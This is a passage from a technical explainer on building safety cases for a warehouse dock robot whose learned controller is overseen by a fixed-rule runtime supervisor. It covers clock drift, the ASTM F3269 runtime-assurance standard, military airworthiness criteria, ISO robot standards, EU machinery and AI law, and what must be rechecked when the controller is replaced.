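2. The state is correct and fresh.
   - The supervisor never uses a state more than 0.2 s old.
   - The position error stays below 0.10 m.
   - The dock edge is where the map puts it.
   - The sensors detect people in time.
3. The fallback works from the robot's present state.
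   - The brakes achieve 1.0 m/s² with every permitted load.
   - The robot can safely stand still wherever it stops.
4. The check and the fallback run in time.
   - The supervisor completes a check every 0.05 s.
   - The fallback runs within 0.05 s of a switch.

| Premise | Main evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No bypass | Design review, and attempts to send motor commands from every other program | A service mode or later update opens another path |
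| 2. Correct, fresh state | Position errors measured against an accurate reference, detection tests with people, clock tests | All the sources share an error, such as a wrong coordinate for the edge |
| 3. Working fallback | Proof of the stopping distance, and brake tests with the heaviest load | The brakes wear or the floor gets wet after the tests |
| 4. Timing | Worst-case timing analysis, and measurements with every program running | A delay is too rare to appear in the tests |

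Premise 2 depends most on things the manufacturer doesn't control. Warehouse staff move racks, people wear dark clothes, and somebody may rebuild the dock without updating the map.

The tree covers only dangers that the supervisor can prevent. Others, such as a battery fire or a load falling off a parked robot, each need their own branch with different evidence.

### One untested clock

Suppose the manufacturer has collected everything in the table except the clock tests. The scanner's clock gains 50 microseconds every second, which is plausible for a cheap quartz clock, and nothing synchronises it with the supervisor's. After 33 minutes, it is 0.1 s ahead of the supervisor's clock. A scan that is 0.3 s old then looks 0.2 s old, so the supervisor accepts it.

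At full speed, the supervisor's threshold is 1.675 m, which allows for 0.2 s of state age and a position error of 0.10 m. A robot that measures 1.68 m to the edge passes the check. But if the scan is 0.3 s old and the position error is at its limit, the robot is actually 1.13 m from the edge. In the worst case, it travels another 0.15 m before braking starts and stops 14.5 cm past the edge.

Because the test is missing, the claim about state age is unsupported, and so is premise 2, which depends on it. The top claim needs all four premises, so it is unsupported too. More brake tests can't compensate, because they measure only how far the robot travels once the brakes are on.

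The manufacturer can repair the argument by synchronising the clocks and measuring the remaining difference over a whole shift. Alternatively, the warehouse can build a kerb at the dock edge that is strong enough to stop the robot. With the kerb, the claim about the edge holds if either the kerb or the supervisor works, so a clock error alone no longer sends the robot over. The kerb doesn't protect people in the aisle, so the supervisor still needs a correct clock to protect them.

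It is easy to find a claim in a safety case that lacks evidence, but harder to notice that a necessary claim is missing. Reviewers who did not build the robot should therefore look for ways the top claim could be false even if every listed claim were true.

### The aviation practice for runtime assurance

Aviation has a published standard for this kind of supervisor, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually known by its number, F3269-21. The standards body ASTM lists it as active. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes this edition and its predecessor of 2017 as the first recommendations for certifying runtime assurance. ASTM wrote it mainly for unmanned aircraft. It calls the untrusted controller a "complex function" and surrounds it with four components:

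- The input manager checks the data before the other components use them.
- The safety monitor decides whether the controller may stay in charge.
- The switch passes on the output of whichever source the monitor has selected, and no other.
- One or more recovery functions act as the fallback.

The designers first assess what harm a failure of the controller could cause. Its severity determines how rigorously they must develop the four components. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain the principle as the drafters understood it before the final edition. If the controller's job would normally require aviation's highest assurance level, A, the components that supervise it need level A. The same standard of evidence therefore applies, but to a smaller program that is easier to verify.

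The input manager must run basic tests on all untrusted data, such as checking for values outside the permitted range. ASTM also mentions checks for "not a number", a value that can make a badly written braking rule fail. The input manager must then compare all data with known models of behaviour. For example, a robot can compare a change in its reported position with how far its wheels have turned. The input manager must also output information about the quality of the data, such as accuracy and latency, so that a monitor receiving a distance can also find out how old it is.

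After these checks, the other components may treat the data as trusted. This is the weakest step in the standard, because the checks can show that data are plausible but not that they are correct. A map that puts the dock edge a metre too far away would pass every check. Redundant sources could reveal some such errors, but ASTM only suggests using them. The safety case therefore needs the error analysis and the failure data as well.

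Designers must also determine the system's coverage, the set of conditions in which at least one monitor and at least one recovery function work. If the dock robot's monitor can detect people in the aisles and on the loading dock, but engineers have shown that braking works only in the aisles, then the coverage is only the aisles and the robot must stay off the dock. ASTM also requires designers to account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery, which would include the clock error above.

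The standard is less strict about false stops, recommending but not requiring that designers set an acceptable rate of false alarms. It also sets no general limits for latency or position error, and leaves the integration of hardware and software to other processes. Designers have to turn the standard's requirements into specific ones for their own aircraft and then verify those. Readers can therefore learn how a supervisor is organised from a statement that the product follows F3269, but they learn little about how often the supervisor fails.

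### A neural network under military airworthiness rules

Rowanhill and colleagues tried to apply an existing certification system, the US military's airworthiness criteria (MIL-HDBK-516C), to a neural-network controller with a barrier filter. These criteria assume that engineers can verify the control function itself. In sections 14 and 15, the researchers found two criteria that a complex network could not meet by the usual methods. One requires an evaluation of whether the software contributes to hazards, and the other requires a plan for verifying every function of the system.

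For both, they replaced direct verification of the network with an argument about the filter. The main steps are:

1. Every command from the network passes through the filter.
2. The filter sends only commands that satisfy the safety constraints.
3. Engineers have derived a correct barrier function for each constraint.
4. The filter can always satisfy all the barrier functions at once.

The last step rules out conflicts like the dock robot's, where braking hard enough to stop before the edge would tip over its tall load.

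Rowanhill and colleagues count 51 pieces of evidence that an engineer would have to collect for these arguments. Most are analyses. The 51 include 11 items of proof and mathematical analysis and five sets of simulation results, but only one item of performance analysis and testing. For the barrier functions, documentation is the evidence that control rates and latencies are known. That may be enough for a component with a guaranteed response time, but a data sheet would not have shown that the dock robot's two clocks were drifting apart. To show that state is fresh, engineers should also take measurements on the finished machine.

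The argument satisfies the hazard criterion only for hazards that the filter's constraints prevent, so someone has to identify the hazards first. The companion paper *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) applies a hazard-analysis method to such a design. Rowanhill and colleagues also ran out of time to analyse other important parts of the criteria, including sections 4 and 6, which concern systems and control behaviour. They worked with an abstract design and did not certify an aircraft, and they say that domain and regulatory experts must still judge the quality of any argument built this way. Even so, their work is good evidence that a safety case can accommodate a network nobody can verify.

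### Standards for ground robots

The main standard for the dock robot is still the 2023 edition of ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks. Its revision is only a draft, so manufacturers should expect changes.

If the robot also carried an arm, the arm would fall under ISO 10218:2025. The previous edition required performance level d for all safety-related control functions. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition lists a default level for each function, such as d for a protective stop and c for an emergency stop. Designers may depart from these defaults if they carry out a more thorough risk assessment.

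CEN's *EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), the European version of the part on complete robot applications, does not cover the mobility of arms mounted on driverless trucks and other mobile platforms. A manufacturer that follows both standards still has to argue that the arm and the truck are safe together. For example, the truck's emergency braking might tip the robot over when the arm is holding a heavy box at full reach.

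UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, is closer in form to the tree above. Rowanhill and colleagues cite it as an example of the growing use of safety arguments for new technology. Manufacturers of warehouse robots can also use its method.

The most directly relevant work on functional safety and AI is ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024. It discusses AI used inside a safety function separately from conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. The dock robot's fixed-rule supervisor is a conventional function of this kind. As a technical report, the document offers guidance but sets no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot certify a robot against it.

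### The law in the European Union

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. According to *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from the German statutory accident insurers (DGUV), manufacturers will have no period in which they can choose between the two. On 7 September 2026, the EU listed ISO 10218:2025, which covers robot arms, as a harmonised standard. Manufacturers who follow it can presume that they meet the legal requirements it covers. However, IBF Solutions reports that the EU listed the standard under the old Directive, which limits the listing's value because the Directive has only about three months left.

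The Regulation requires an outside body to assess six categories of machinery. According to a European Parliament summary, two of them concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. A supervisor that kept learning from people during use would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" describes a network that engineers train once and then freeze. A fixed braking rule does not qualify, and a learned controller should not either if nobody relies on it for a safety function.

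The EU originally meant the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI to apply directly to AI that performs safety functions in machines. Under an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, the European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). Until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers can rely on those for the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that harmonised machinery standards for AI don't exist yet, but that the Machinery Regulation's general health and safety requirements still apply in full.

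European trade unions object to the change. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague and never applies the emergency brake, and it warns of two years without binding rules specific to AI in machines. The AI Act's own high-risk rules for such products don't take effect until August 2028, so the gap is smaller than it sounds. The stronger objection is that nobody yet knows how completely the Commission will transfer the requirements.

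Under the amended AI Act, published on EUR-Lex, a component is a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure endangers people. A learned controller that drives a heavy robot could meet the second condition even though nobody relies on it for safety. Its manufacturer could argue that the supervisor prevents the harm, but the definition doesn't mention such protection. If regulators disagree with the manufacturer, a new controller might need a legal assessment even when the engineering argument hasn't changed.

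### When engineers can replace the controller

Manufacturers often justify a supervisor by saying that it makes the controller easy to replace. Wan and colleagues make the strongest version of this claim, proving that replacing the controller, even mid-run, does not change their bound on the risk as long as the state estimate, the check and the fallback stay the same. A worse controller then reduces only performance, because the robot spends more time under its fallback.

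Other sources make weaker claims. ASTM allows upgrades to the controller after certification, but its stated aim is to minimise changes to the certification, which implies that some may be needed. Rowanhill and colleagues still include claims about the controller in their argument, though a simpler set than they would need without the filter.

The dock robot's manufacturer can keep the existing safety case after replacing the controller if these conditions hold:

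1. The supervisor, state estimator, fallback and all their settings are the same as before.
2. The new controller's commands stay within the range that the proof assumes.
3. Every deadline still holds with the new controller running under full load.
4. The robot meets no more dangerous situations per shift than the case assumes, and its sensing errors stay within their limits on the new routes.
5. The new controller shares no sensor, program or power supply with the supervisor that the old one did not.

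The command range matters most for a supervisor like SOTER's. Its threshold of 0.71 m at 1.0 m/s was calculated for an acceleration of at most 1.0 m/s². If the new controller can command 2.0 m/s², the robot may cover 0.11 m in two decision periods and reach 1.2 m/s, from which it needs 0.72 m to stop. The threshold should therefore be 0.83 m. With the old threshold, the robot could end up 12 cm past the edge. A verified clamp on the commands prevents this, and engineers then only have to confirm that the clamp is still in place.

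The supervisor's timing can change even if its code does not. Suppose a larger network takes up so much of the processor it shares with the supervisor that the fallback runs 0.15 s after a switch instead of 0.05 s. The brakes come on 0.1 s late, and the robot can stop 14.5 cm past the edge, as it did with the bad clock. Running the supervisor on a separate processor removes most of this risk, but engineers should still repeat the timing test because the two processors may share a network cable or a memory chip.

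The reliability calculation gave a risk per demand, so the accident rate also depends on how often dangerous situations arise. If the new controller finds shorter routes that pass the dock three times as often, the accident rate can triple even though every component works as well as before. Wan and colleagues' bound covers a whole run, so it avoids this problem if its assumptions hold for every possible controller.

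Changes to components that the controller and supervisor share are the easiest to overlook. For example, a controller update might include a new camera driver that the supervisor also uses. Earlier tests of the supervisor's sensing would then no longer apply, even though its own code is unchanged. The manufacturer should therefore compare everything installed on the robot before and after an update, including drivers, maps and calibration files.

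This work requires an inventory, a timing test and a new review of the routes, but no new proof. If the case relies on a figure for the controller's own failures, it also requires about 3,000 demands. A hundred robots with ten demands each per shift would collect those in three days, working one shift a day. This is much less work than verifying the new controller, but a manufacturer that updates its robots overnight and sends them straight back to work has not done it.

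### Certifying a learned supervisor

The dock robot's supervisor is a short program with fixed rules. In its slides *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), the aircraft-equipment maker Collins Aerospace asks whether engineers can define a monitor and a backup that are simpler to verify than the learned component. In the company's own demonstration, which was a favourable case, a network estimated the position of a runway's centre line from camera images to steer an aircraft on the ground, and several different monitors based on conventional algorithms checked the result.

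The best argument for a learned supervisor is that fixed rules miss some dangers, as with Waymo's burning vehicle. A network that misses one kneeling person in 1,000 would protect kneeling people better than a rule that can't detect them at all. The Machinery Regulation allows machine learning in safety functions but requires an outside assessor to evaluate such systems.

A learned supervisor is as hard to verify as the controller. ASTM's definition of a complex function includes anything designers have not developed under accepted aviation assurance practices. Without an accepted practice for neural networks, a learned supervisor is itself a complex function and needs its own supervisor.

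Testing alone is also slow. Engineers would need three million hours without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence that a network fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, the upper limit for performance level d. A thousand robots, each working 3,000 hours a year, would take a year to accumulate those hours for each version of the network. Assessors can also consider how engineers designed and trained the network, but without harmonised machinery standards for AI it is hard to predict what they will accept.

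The tree of claims can help determine when certification is necessary. If the claim that the robot detects people rests entirely on the certified scanner, a camera network can stop the robot in additional cases without supporting any claim. The manufacturer then has to show only that the network's stops are harmless and that it can't override the scanner. If a claim depends on the network, for example because only the camera can detect a load hanging from a crane, the network performs a safety function and needs evidence appropriate to that function. Until assessors establish what that evidence should be, the warehouse would do better to keep the robot out of the area under the crane.
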